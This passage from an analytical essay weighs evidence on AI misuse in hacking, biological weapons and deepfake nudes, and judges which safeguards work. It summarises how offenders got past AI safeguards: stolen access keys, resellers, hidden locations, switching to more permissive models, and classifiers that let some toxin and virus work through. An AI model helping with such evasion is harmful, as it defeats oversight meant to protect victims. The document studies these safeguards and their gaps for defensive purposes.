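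Several attackers didn't pay for the AI they used. The activist ran his month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In Becker's terms, using stolen keys removes part of the effort, *c*, and lowers the chance of conviction, *p*, because the activity appears to come from the keys' owners.

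### Flaws found and flaws used

Forums and company reports each cover only some attackers, while counts of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can use to break in, cover attackers of every kind. Researchers publish each flaw under a number so that users can install a fix, and security firms track which ones attackers have used.

The number of published software flaws more than doubled in 2026. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November. Another count, CVE.ICU, was at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search code for flaws.

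Attackers used only about 1.4% of these flaws, according to VulnCheck. The number they used is also growing, though estimates of the growth differ.

| Who counted | Published flaws | Flaws that attackers are known to have used |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10%, to 495 |
| Cisco Talos, October 2026 against a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
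| Google, January to August 2026 | Doubled between January and August | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

The VulnCheck figures come from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), those of Cisco's security researchers from *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), and Google's from *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double* (Greig, 2026). Google's count of 141 covers only eight months, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts Google's increase at almost 100%, perhaps because it compares the same months of each year. Google counts far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck, so it presumably applies a stricter test.

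Garrity's data are the most reassuring. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. He also traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, and attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%). A VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

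The share of flaws that attackers use is a poor measure of harm, because if the total doubles and the share stays the same, attackers exploit twice as many flaws. If 1.4% held for all 100,000 flaws, attackers had used about 1,400 by mid-November, nearly 60% more than the 884 that VulnCheck added to its list in all of 2025. The share could also fall to 0.5% while attackers exploited as many flaws as before, if AI tools found thousands of minor flaws that nobody would bother to use. Microsoft fixed 1,415 flaws in its October release, and attackers had used one of them by then.

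The latest figures are also incomplete, because evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw is published. According to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, attackers had used 422 of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. Those 422 were less than half of the 884 flaws, and the rest dated from earlier years. Attackers may likewise start using many of the flaws published in 2026 only in 2027.

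The median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google's analysts think criminals may be using AI more to work out attacks from published fixes and announcements than to discover unknown flaws. That would be an advance, since VulnCheck (2026) found that much of the AI-written attack code circulating in 2025 didn't work or was fake.

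The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure how much hacking there is. One flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations, but it counts the same as one that a spy used once. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen login details, which wouldn't appear in these figures. AI could therefore increase hacking a great deal while the number of exploited flaws grew only modestly.

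### Why the sources differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that the researchers were looking at different people, at different times, with different tools.

| Source | Population | Period | AI in use | How cases got in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Members of open forums, mostly small-scale offenders | November 2022 to December 2025 | Chatbots and older open-weight models, with few agents | Keyword search, then sampling |
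| Guru and colleagues | Users whom Anthropic banned | March 2025 to March 2026 | Claude, with 80% of users on Claude Code | Enough detail to classify |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Selected spies, criminals and activists | December 2025 to August 2026 | Claude models other than the strongest | Notable or new |
| Garrity | Attackers of every kind | January to June 2026 | Unknown | Somebody noticed an attack |

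Many people on the forums want to hack, but few do it well. Suppose that 100,000 people use the forums and that AI turns one in 200 into a capable intruder. This would add 500 capable intruders, perhaps a large increase over the previous number. But a researcher who read 3,203 threads by different members would find only about 16 from these people, who would have good reasons not to discuss their success in public. The total amount of hacking can therefore rise sharply even if the typical member gains nothing from AI.

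Timing explains more of it. The forum data cover three years, and for most of that time a chatbot could write code but couldn't run it, read the error and try again. Guru and colleagues found that the share of riskier accounts jumped in their second six months, which overlap with only about the last three months of the forum data. Hughes and colleagues allow that a major innovation could spread in 2026. Their evidence doesn't contradict a change after their data ended.

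The models also improved, and all of the hacking cases in the September report involved Claude models weaker than the strongest. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, and says that safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to do harmful hacking tasks. Guru and colleagues describe an early version of Mythos as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. The cases therefore probably understate what criminals could do with the best models if they were unrestricted, and they fit the argument that safeguards are preventing some harm.

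Each source also has its biases. Hughes and colleagues point out that security firms and AI companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and Anthropic chose its September cases for being notable and new. The academics are openly sceptical of the AI industry's claims, and they interpreted the forum posts themselves. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it benefits when customers conclude that most flaws don't matter.

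The sources all fit together most easily if AI first made capable hackers more productive and then, in late 2025 and 2026, began to replace some of the skilled people they used to need. There is still no proof that AI has also turned many complete beginners into hackers, because forum members said little about beginners succeeding this way and the published cases mostly involve people with some background.

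### Can anyone hack now?

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures. In one, offenders use AI to save time, as ordinary programmers do, and the business of crime stays much the same. In the other, one person can buy or download a system that does the work of a criminal gang. At the end of 2025 they saw mostly the first, with a few signs of the second.

Anthropic's cases suggest that the second came closer in 2026. Several operations ran on free, publicly available software that links an AI model to hacking tools and moves from one stage of an attack to the next. Attackers still need a capable model, and hosted models come with safeguards and the risk of a ban, so access to the model has become one of the main obstacles. Attackers can get around it with stolen keys, and a strong enough open-weight model would also remove it.

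Some attackers also struggle to make money from their attacks. A thief has to persuade a victim to pay or find a buyer for the data, and AI has done little to make that easier. Anthropic expects attackers to earn about as much from each victim as before but to spend much less on each attack, which would make smaller organisations worth attacking. By Herley's reasoning about targeted attacks, these could include a village school or a small charity.

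The flaw counts give some evidence of such a shift. A third of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data for the first half of 2026 were in software for running websites, a larger share than in earlier years. Much of that software was add-ons for WordPress, which many small sites use. The increase doesn't prove a shift, because firms that specialise in WordPress security were among the most active reporters and now record many more flaws than they used to.

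An attacker who doesn't want money avoids this obstacle. The French-speaking activist wanted to expose people, and he did so by publishing the data. Like the pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate, he needed no buyer or payment to cause harm. If hacking becomes a mass activity, it may grow fastest among people with political or personal grudges, because they face the fewest remaining obstacles.

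So far, though, this harm has come mainly from a small number of capable offenders, and it is large. One criminal collective gained access to more passenger records than there are people in many countries. Most of those passengers will probably suffer less than a girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her, and the number of records doesn't make the two harms comparable. But measured by the number of people affected or the importance of the institutions attacked, hacking by skilled groups is not a minor part of AI misuse. The claim that the harm came mostly from people with little skill holds much better for sexual images than for hacking.

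AI could also increase hacking by putting skilled developers out of work, even if it teaches nobody to hack. From mid-2025, forum members increasingly worried about losing their jobs in software, and some complained that beginners with AI tools had flooded the market for freelance work. Hughes and colleagues suggest that lay-offs might push experienced developers into fraud and cybercrime.

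## Biological weapons and the limits of a short record

A laid-off programmer who turns to crime already has most of what hacking takes. Someone planning a biological attack has to get materials and equipment, do difficult laboratory work, check that the product works as intended, and use it without being caught. AI can explain how to do these things much more easily than it can do them. When one step gets easier, the others still limit how much happens, as when password thieves ran short of money mules.

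An attacker must also want the result of a biological attack, and almost nobody does, so easy access to advice on biological weapons would create far fewer new offenders than easy access to fake nudes did.

### How few people would try

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He multiplied guesses for how many people have a suitable education, how many of them could make the virus without being stopped, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would spread into an epidemic. He assumed that about 3 in 10 million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and about 3 in 100 million science and engineering graduates would try each year.

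He then imagined AI systems that could help plan the attack and coach people through the laboratory work, so that an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza.

| | Baseline | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | about 1% |
| Range he considers plausible | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
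| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of those added belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely than specialists to attempt an attack. He also assumes that one attack in five becomes an epidemic. His figures therefore imply roughly one attack every 130 years at the baseline and one every 20 years with AI coaching. But his central guess for deaths in a single epidemic is 2.5 million, so one could outweigh many common harms.

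Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with a median of 0.1% a year rising to 0.6%. This is somewhat reassuring, although they had seen his numbers when they made their estimates. The model leaves out states, as well as weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

### The novice trial

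The estimate depends heavily on whether AI can teach laboratory skills. Righetti helped to test this in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a Massachusetts lab for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

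The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations for dangerous content.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about two and a half.

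The interval is wide because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

The AI group tended to do better on other measures. Of the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74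 to 2.62. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result surprised forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it before anyone knew the outcome. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

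Participants in the trial had some advantages over an attacker: an equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and separate tasks that they did not have to join into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, while a determined attacker might spend years. The trial also tested only novices. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems and took part in the trial, points out that helping a team of experts design something new is a different danger. Testing that would be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define for something that has never been done. Models also kept advancing, with four new frontier models released while the trial was running.

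### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The trial's implications for newer models depend on why the novices failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words, in which case a better chatbot would help little. If they failed because the models gave bad advice, a better chatbot might help a lot.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them together. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 went on to succeed, which suggests that the problem was their practical lab skills. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces,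 including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

Choosing the pieces is a computational problem, and 2025 models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, because people who chose correctly were probably more careful than the rest, but bad advice clearly explains part of the failure.

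The result also fits the gap between laboratory work and computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

Some specialists think that people have relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemistry and built a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can acquire practical skills, but it involved explosives rather than viruses, and it doesn't show how many amateurs try and fail,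 since failures attract less attention.

Only another trial with current models would settle the matter. Parry and colleagues' forecasters, who answered before the reanalysis came out, expected 7% of a group with AI access to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### Five biological cases on Claude

Laboratory trials show what people could do with AI. Evidence of what people have tried to do is much scarcer, and Anthropic says that no company had published any from its own platform before its September 2026 report. The report describes five cases, all of which involved working scientists:

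- A scientist wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests.
- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a whole grant application about how a family of viruses evades the immune system. It took about an hour, and the classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
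- Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins, partly for medical purposes. The classifiers mostly let this through as well, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons.

The users had hidden their locations or gone through middlemen to get around Anthropic's ban on their countries. Anthropic banned the accounts but writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The published evidence proves that the users broke Anthropic's access rules, but misuse is only a possibility. A separate sweep of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states found about 35 biological research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

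Outsiders can't check any of this, because only Anthropic holds the evidence. The company withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, partly for the sensible reason that exposing scientists who may be innocent could endanger them. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes an X user who complained that the media repeat unverifiable claims by Anthropic without asking questions, and mentions wider accusations that AI companies stir up panic to show off how powerful their models are.

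Experts read the cases very differently. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who had reviewed Anthropic's report before its release, called them "chilling examples" of weapons developers using AI, according to Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. The viruses are current threats to public health, he said, and armies study diseases to protect their own troops. Another expert thought the users could have been ordinary scientists who wanted the same tools as their American colleagues.

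Koblentz has the better argument on intent, because no published evidence distinguishes a weapons programme from ambitious science done under a ban. He accepts that the secrecy could be a warning sign, but scientists in countries Anthropic has blocked have to hide their location whatever they are working on. The cases do show that trained virologists want frontier models badly enough to evade controls. Laboratory skill is not the bottleneck for them, and the novice trial did not measure how much the models help people with their training.

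### How companies rate their own models

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of weapon, made by better-resourced groups, as low but with substantial uncertainty. Both ratings describe the risk that remains after Anthropic's safeguards, so they do not measure what the models could do without them.

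Tests had clearly placed Anthropic's 2025 models well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By September, the company could no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it had put stronger restrictions on Claude Fable 5. This does not establish that the current models are dangerous.

In a 2025 warning quoted by Righetti, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" make known biological threats. Its newer tests focus more on research ability. In one, the model must predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project it can carry out by itself (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

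Reflection, another developer, compared its Beam model with the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an aid to novices planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither gives novices material help, but says that the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. A trial like that could easily miss a real effect, so it is safer to conclude that it found no clear help than that the models give none.

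All these ratings come from the companies that sell or release the models. Gounder quotes Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as saying that no US government policy requires such assessments.

### What four quiet years can show

In the four years since ChatGPT appeared, nobody is known to have caused a catastrophe with a biological weapon made with AI's help. A simple probability calculation shows that this is only weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

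Suppose that such catastrophes happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then

P(none) = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that the record leaves open, set this chance at 5% for four years:

e^(−4λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 per year

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is about 3 divided by the length of the clean record. At a rate of 0.75 a year, the world would suffer three catastrophes every four years on average, but the chance of four years without any would still be one in twenty. At lower rates, a clean four years would be more likely.

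| Average rate per year | Chance of four clean years |
|---|---|
| 0.15% (Righetti's baseline) | 99.4% |
| 1% (with AI coaching) | 96% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 75% | 5% |

The figure of 0.75 is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate. Hardly anyone believes the rate is close to it, but their reasons come from other evidence, such as how rare biological attacks were before AI and how difficult they are to carry out.

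The serious disagreement is between rates like 0.15% and 1%, and there the record is almost useless. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely and then saw four clean years should now give the lower rate a probability of

0.994 ÷ (0.994 + 0.961) ≈ 50.8%

It would take about 80 years without an attack to make the lower rate twice as likely as the higher one, and about 300 to reduce the upper limit to 1%.

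The rate is also not constant if the danger grows with the models. In that case, the clean record limits only the sum of the yearly rates, which must be below about 3. If the early chatbots were harmless and all the risk arrived in 2026, the rate for that year could be as high as about 3 catastrophes, so the record rules out practically nothing. Preparing an attack also takes time, so one that somebody began planning with a 2026 model would probably not have happened yet.

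The count of zero is also uncertain. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of a virus already in circulation would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. People would notice a catastrophe, but they might not learn its cause.

None of this is evidence that the danger is real. The same arithmetic gives a limit of 0.75 for anything that hasn't happened in four years, including things that can't happen. The record is compatible with a rate of zero, and someone who answers every quiet year with "it's too early to tell" will never change their mind because of one. The fear about elections was easier to test, because many countries voted in 2024 and researchers could look for effects in each.

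Because biological catastrophes are rare, evidence about the risk of biological weapons has to come from more common events, such as failed plots, arrests and trials of what people can do with AI. Before Parry and colleagues' forecasters knew the result of the novice trial, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, was 0.3%. Afterwards it was 0.2%. They also said that if a new trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, they would put the chance at 0.7%. The eight-week laboratory trial thus moved their estimates far more than a few years without a catastrophe should.

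### Did safeguards keep the record clean?

At least for novices, company safeguards are unlikely to be the main reason there were no AI-assisted biological attacks in the first few years. Hong and colleagues' participants used 2025 models with the classifiers switched off and still gained little, so safeguards can't have prevented much harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to trained people or to the stronger models that came later.

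The best evidence that safeguards now matter is Anthropic's bird flu case, where the classifiers kept a capable researcher on weak models for weeks. The case of the mosquito-borne virus points the other way. The platform serving the scientists in that case began using another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, and its operators were back on Claude within days of the ban. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered. One company's refusal prevents harm only if the user has no good alternative, and open-weight models can be alternatives that nobody can withdraw.

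The clean record can't show whether safeguards reduced the risk. If they cut it from 2% a year to 1%, the chance of four clean years would rise from 92% to 96%. A single four-year record couldn't reveal that difference, even though halving the risk would be a great achievement. Repeating the novice trial using the same model, with safeguards on for one group and off for the other, would answer the question for novices within months.

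## Which safeguards reach which harms

When Claude refused to help with the mosquito-borne virus, the platform serving the scientists turned to another company's model. Offenders can get around most safeguards in a similar way, so the harm that a safeguard prevents depends on what people do after it stops them. As a rough formula:

harm prevented = people who try × share the safeguard stops × share of those who then give up

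Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot for a fake nude, a filter stops 90% of them, and a tenth of the people it stops give up instead of finding another tool. The filter prevents 9,000 fakes. A filter that stopped 99% would prevent only 900 more. If other tools became so hard to find that a fifth gave up, the original filter would prevent 18,000. A company controls how strong its own filter is, but the share of people who give up depends mostly on what tools others offer.

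| Where someone can stop misuse | Information available there | Misuse it stops best | Where offenders go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | One request or conversation | Requests that are plainly harmful | Open-weight models, or companies with looser rules |
| The account | One customer's requests over time | Repeated, large-scale misuse | New accounts, resellers, stolen keys |
| The distributor | Advertisements, payments, links and posts | Casual use, and businesses that need customers | Cryptocurrency, smaller networks, direct links |
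| The law | Complaints and investigations | Businesses with staff or assets in the country | Other countries |
| The victim | Whatever reaches the victim | Fraud that needs the victim's cooperation | Other victims |

### Refusals and filters

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and many add filters, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Both work best when the request itself reveals the harm. Few people need detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus, so a filter can block such requests with little effect on everyone else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows exemptions from its filters for trusted users, so that biologists with a good reason can still get help.

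A filter can easily recognise a photograph of a clothed woman submitted with a request to undress her. It can't determine whether she agreed, but a company that refuses all such requests doesn't need to know, and will turn away few people with a good reason for asking.

Fraud is much harder to stop at this point. A message asking a stranger about her weekend reads the same whether the sender is lonely or works in a scam compound. Hacking falls between the two, because security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and the Chinese spies of 2025 pretended to be security staff.

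Refusals hold some people back. In the forums Hughes and colleagues studied, members found that tricks for unlocking mainstream chatbots soon stopped working. But filters protect only the models they are attached to.

### Open-weight models and fake nudes

Somebody can build a nudification site by downloading an open-weight image model, training it further on nude pictures, and putting it behind a web page with a payment button. No frontier company is involved, so frontier companies' refusals have no effect on the site. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that at least two of the leading sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

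He and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman who doesn't exist, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight started undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main protection was a box or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had the person's consent.

The developer of an open-weight model can act before publishing it, for example by leaving sexual images out of the training data, which makes the model worse at producing them until somebody trains it further. After publication, the websites that host models for download can act. The largest, Hugging Face, also hosts small web apps, called Spaces, that let visitors use a model in a browser. Its rules ban sexual images made without consent, but an audit by the research group AI Forensics found that only 3% of the Spaces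 it examined moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face could remove such apps from its servers, but not the copies of the models that people have already downloaded.

A social network with its own model is an exception. In early 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and girls on X and shared them there too (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). One company controlled the model, the accounts and the platform where the images spread. It could see the photograph, the request and the result, and a single change could stop people from both making and spreading the images. Small obstacles had probably held many of these users back before, so a large share of them should give up if the company makes that change.

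The same reasoning applies to any company that puts an image editor into a product with hundreds of millions of users. The editor's refusals won't do much about existing nudification sites, but they can prevent another episode like Grok's. X accepted little of the responsibility for that episode and, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, blamed users for what they had typed.

### Monitoring and bans

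The operator of a hosted model can also look at everything a customer does over weeks or months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, describes monitoring as a way to catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". This works for misuse that builds up gradually, such as the Chinese dating studio's automated conversations or a stream of invented news, but it misses a pupil who wants a single picture of a classmate.

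A ban works only if the banned person can't come back. The attackers in Anthropic's cases used stolen access keys and resellers, and one group of scientists returned within days. Stricter identity checks would make returning harder, but they would burden honest users, including people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Companies can limit that burden by checking only those who want the riskiest abilities, which OpenAI calls trust-based access. These checks are practical for a few thousand virologists, but not for everyone who uses AI for everyday tasks like writing an email.

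Social networks and dating sites also watch accounts for signs of scams. Platforms build most of these detection systems separately, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Google. A scammer banned from one platform may therefore look like a new customer to the next.

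### Blocking known images

Platforms cooperate more closely on child abuse images. They rely mainly on perceptual hashes, digital fingerprints that change little when somebody resizes or crops a picture. If a new upload matches a fingerprint on a shared list, the platform can remove and report it without anyone looking at it again. Kelley and colleagues explain that this suited the earlier problem, when a few hundred thousand images circulated repeatedly.

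A newly generated image matches nothing on the list of known illegal images. Once an analyst confirms that it is illegal, its fingerprint can stop copies, but the offender can make a different image in seconds. In 2023 one viral meme brought NCMEC more than a million reports in a day, and its staff coped only because software could group the copies. A million different images would be much harder to process.

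Fingerprints are more useful to someone whose fake nude is spreading, because she needs platforms to block one particular picture. The British government plans to have platforms remove the image everywhere after a single report and block later uploads, according to Digital Watch, a news service on internet policy.

### Shops, search engines, advertisers and payments

Nudification sites need customers, so app stores, search engines and advertising networks can make them harder to find. In November 2025 Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores that were specifically for making nudes, and concluded that the stores' bans had apparently worked. But the Tech Transparency Project found that dozens of apps in the same stores could undress people. The bans had most likely removed only the apps that were advertised for making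 nudes.

Search engines were less effective. Google promised in 2024 to remove large numbers of links to nudification sites or push them down its results. But research by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that it was falling short, according to The Fuller Project, a newsroom that reports on women. When Offlimits searched, pages that compared and promoted the sites were among the first results.

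Meta blocks searches for words such as "nudify" and has sued one company that advertised on its networks. But Mantzarlis still found such ads in December 2026, for the platform behind one of the sites. Indicator had counted thousands of them in 2025.

Payment blocks have a similar record. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reviews earlier research on cutting off the income of harmful sites and finds limited effects. Sites dropped by mainstream advertising networks switched to obscure networks. When card companies withdrew from Civitai, a site for sharing image models, it turned to cryptocurrency.

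All these studies measure whether the sellers survived. None measures how many customers gave up when they couldn't pay by card or find the site on the first page of results, and those are the people these restrictions are most likely to stop. A block that every seller gets around could still prevent many fakes, since removing small obstacles greatly increased use on X.

There is no sign that traffic fell, though. Mantzarlis reports that the ten most-visited sites received more than 38 million visits in October 2026. A year earlier, ten leading sites that Indicator followed received a little over 10 million. The two lists probably contain different sites, so traffic may not have grown almost fourfold.

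### Banks and phone companies

Intermediaries have a better opportunity to intervene in fraud, because the money usually has to pass through a bank. Their measures don't depend on recognising AI, which is an advantage when victims can't tell that AI was used.

In March 2022 Singapore introduced a registry that let organisations protect their names as senders of text messages, which made it harder for scammers to send texts that seemed to come from a bank. The government reported that scams by text message fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because a wave of messages imitating the bank OCBC had made the end of 2021 unusually bad. The police reported that scams of all kinds still rose, from about 23,900 in 2021 to about 31,700 in 2022, and some scammers probably moved to messaging apps and social networks.

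Australia's results are more promising. Its National Anti-Scam Centre began coordinating banks, phone companies, online platforms and the police in July 2023. Reported losses fell from A$2.74 billion in 2023 to A$2.03 billion in 2024, while American losses rose. Nobody can say how much each measure contributed, or whether losses would have fallen anyway, but the decline shows that losses can fall even when scammers have chatbots.

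Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most customers who are tricked by scammers into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The receiving bank therefore loses money when it lets a mule open an account, which gives it a reason to look for mules, the people scammers find hardest to replace. The rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency, so it gives scammers a reason to ask for that instead.

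### When the largest deepfake site closed

The best measurement of what happens when a major site shuts down comes from the closure of MrDeepFakes. By November 2023 the site held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, which had been watched more than 1.5 billion times, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). It closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent. Because the two events were close together, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated them as one and measured what happened on three other forums.

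They compared each forum's deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of the same forum's other pornographic sections. They chose the weights so that the mixture closely followed the deepfake section before the closure. Any gap that opened afterwards was their estimate of the effect. To check whether such a gap was unusual, they ran the same calculation on every other section as if it had been the one affected.

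| Forum | Section | Change per week compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Website A | Deepfakes | 737 more posts, 111 more newly active contributors |
| Website B | AI-generated | 103 more posts, 11 more newly active contributors |
| 4chan | Adult requests | 3,294 more posts |

In each case the gap was larger than for any section used as a check, although 4chan had so few such sections that its result is weaker. Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no clear change. Of 1,000 randomly sampled opening posts in the 4chan section, 86% asked for a sexual fake, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

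Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity elsewhere. It clearly didn't suppress activity on these forums, but the evidence that people moved from MrDeepFakes is weaker. That site had collected fewer than 50,000 posts, or under 200 a week. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week, so former MrDeepFakes members can't account for the increase unless they began posting much more. The increase on Website A also began in mid-March, before either event. The researchers suggest that people may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British one whose first deadline fell on 16 March.

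Better AI tools could also explain the growth in deepfake posting. If image and video generators improved in 2025, they would have increased posting in the deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography that served as the control. In that case, the closure may have had a small effect that the growth hid.

The study tests whether the prospect of punishment and the loss of a major site discouraged people. It doesn't test the law's requirement that platforms remove reported images within 48 hours, which applied only from May 2026, after the data ended. Becker's model is a reason to expect little effect from the prospect of punishment, since a penalty that nobody expects to face deters almost nobody, and the researchers found no sign that anybody was removing images on these forums.

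### Removal laws

A removal law can help a person whose image is on a large, cooperative platform, but it does less about small sites in other countries. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members connected with deepfake pornography, of whom 46 were women, or roughly one in six of the women members.

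Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 22 members, the researchers found a "gateway" page, which put the member's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification tool. For 26, search engines still listed pages on sites that were offline, for example because the authorities had seized them.

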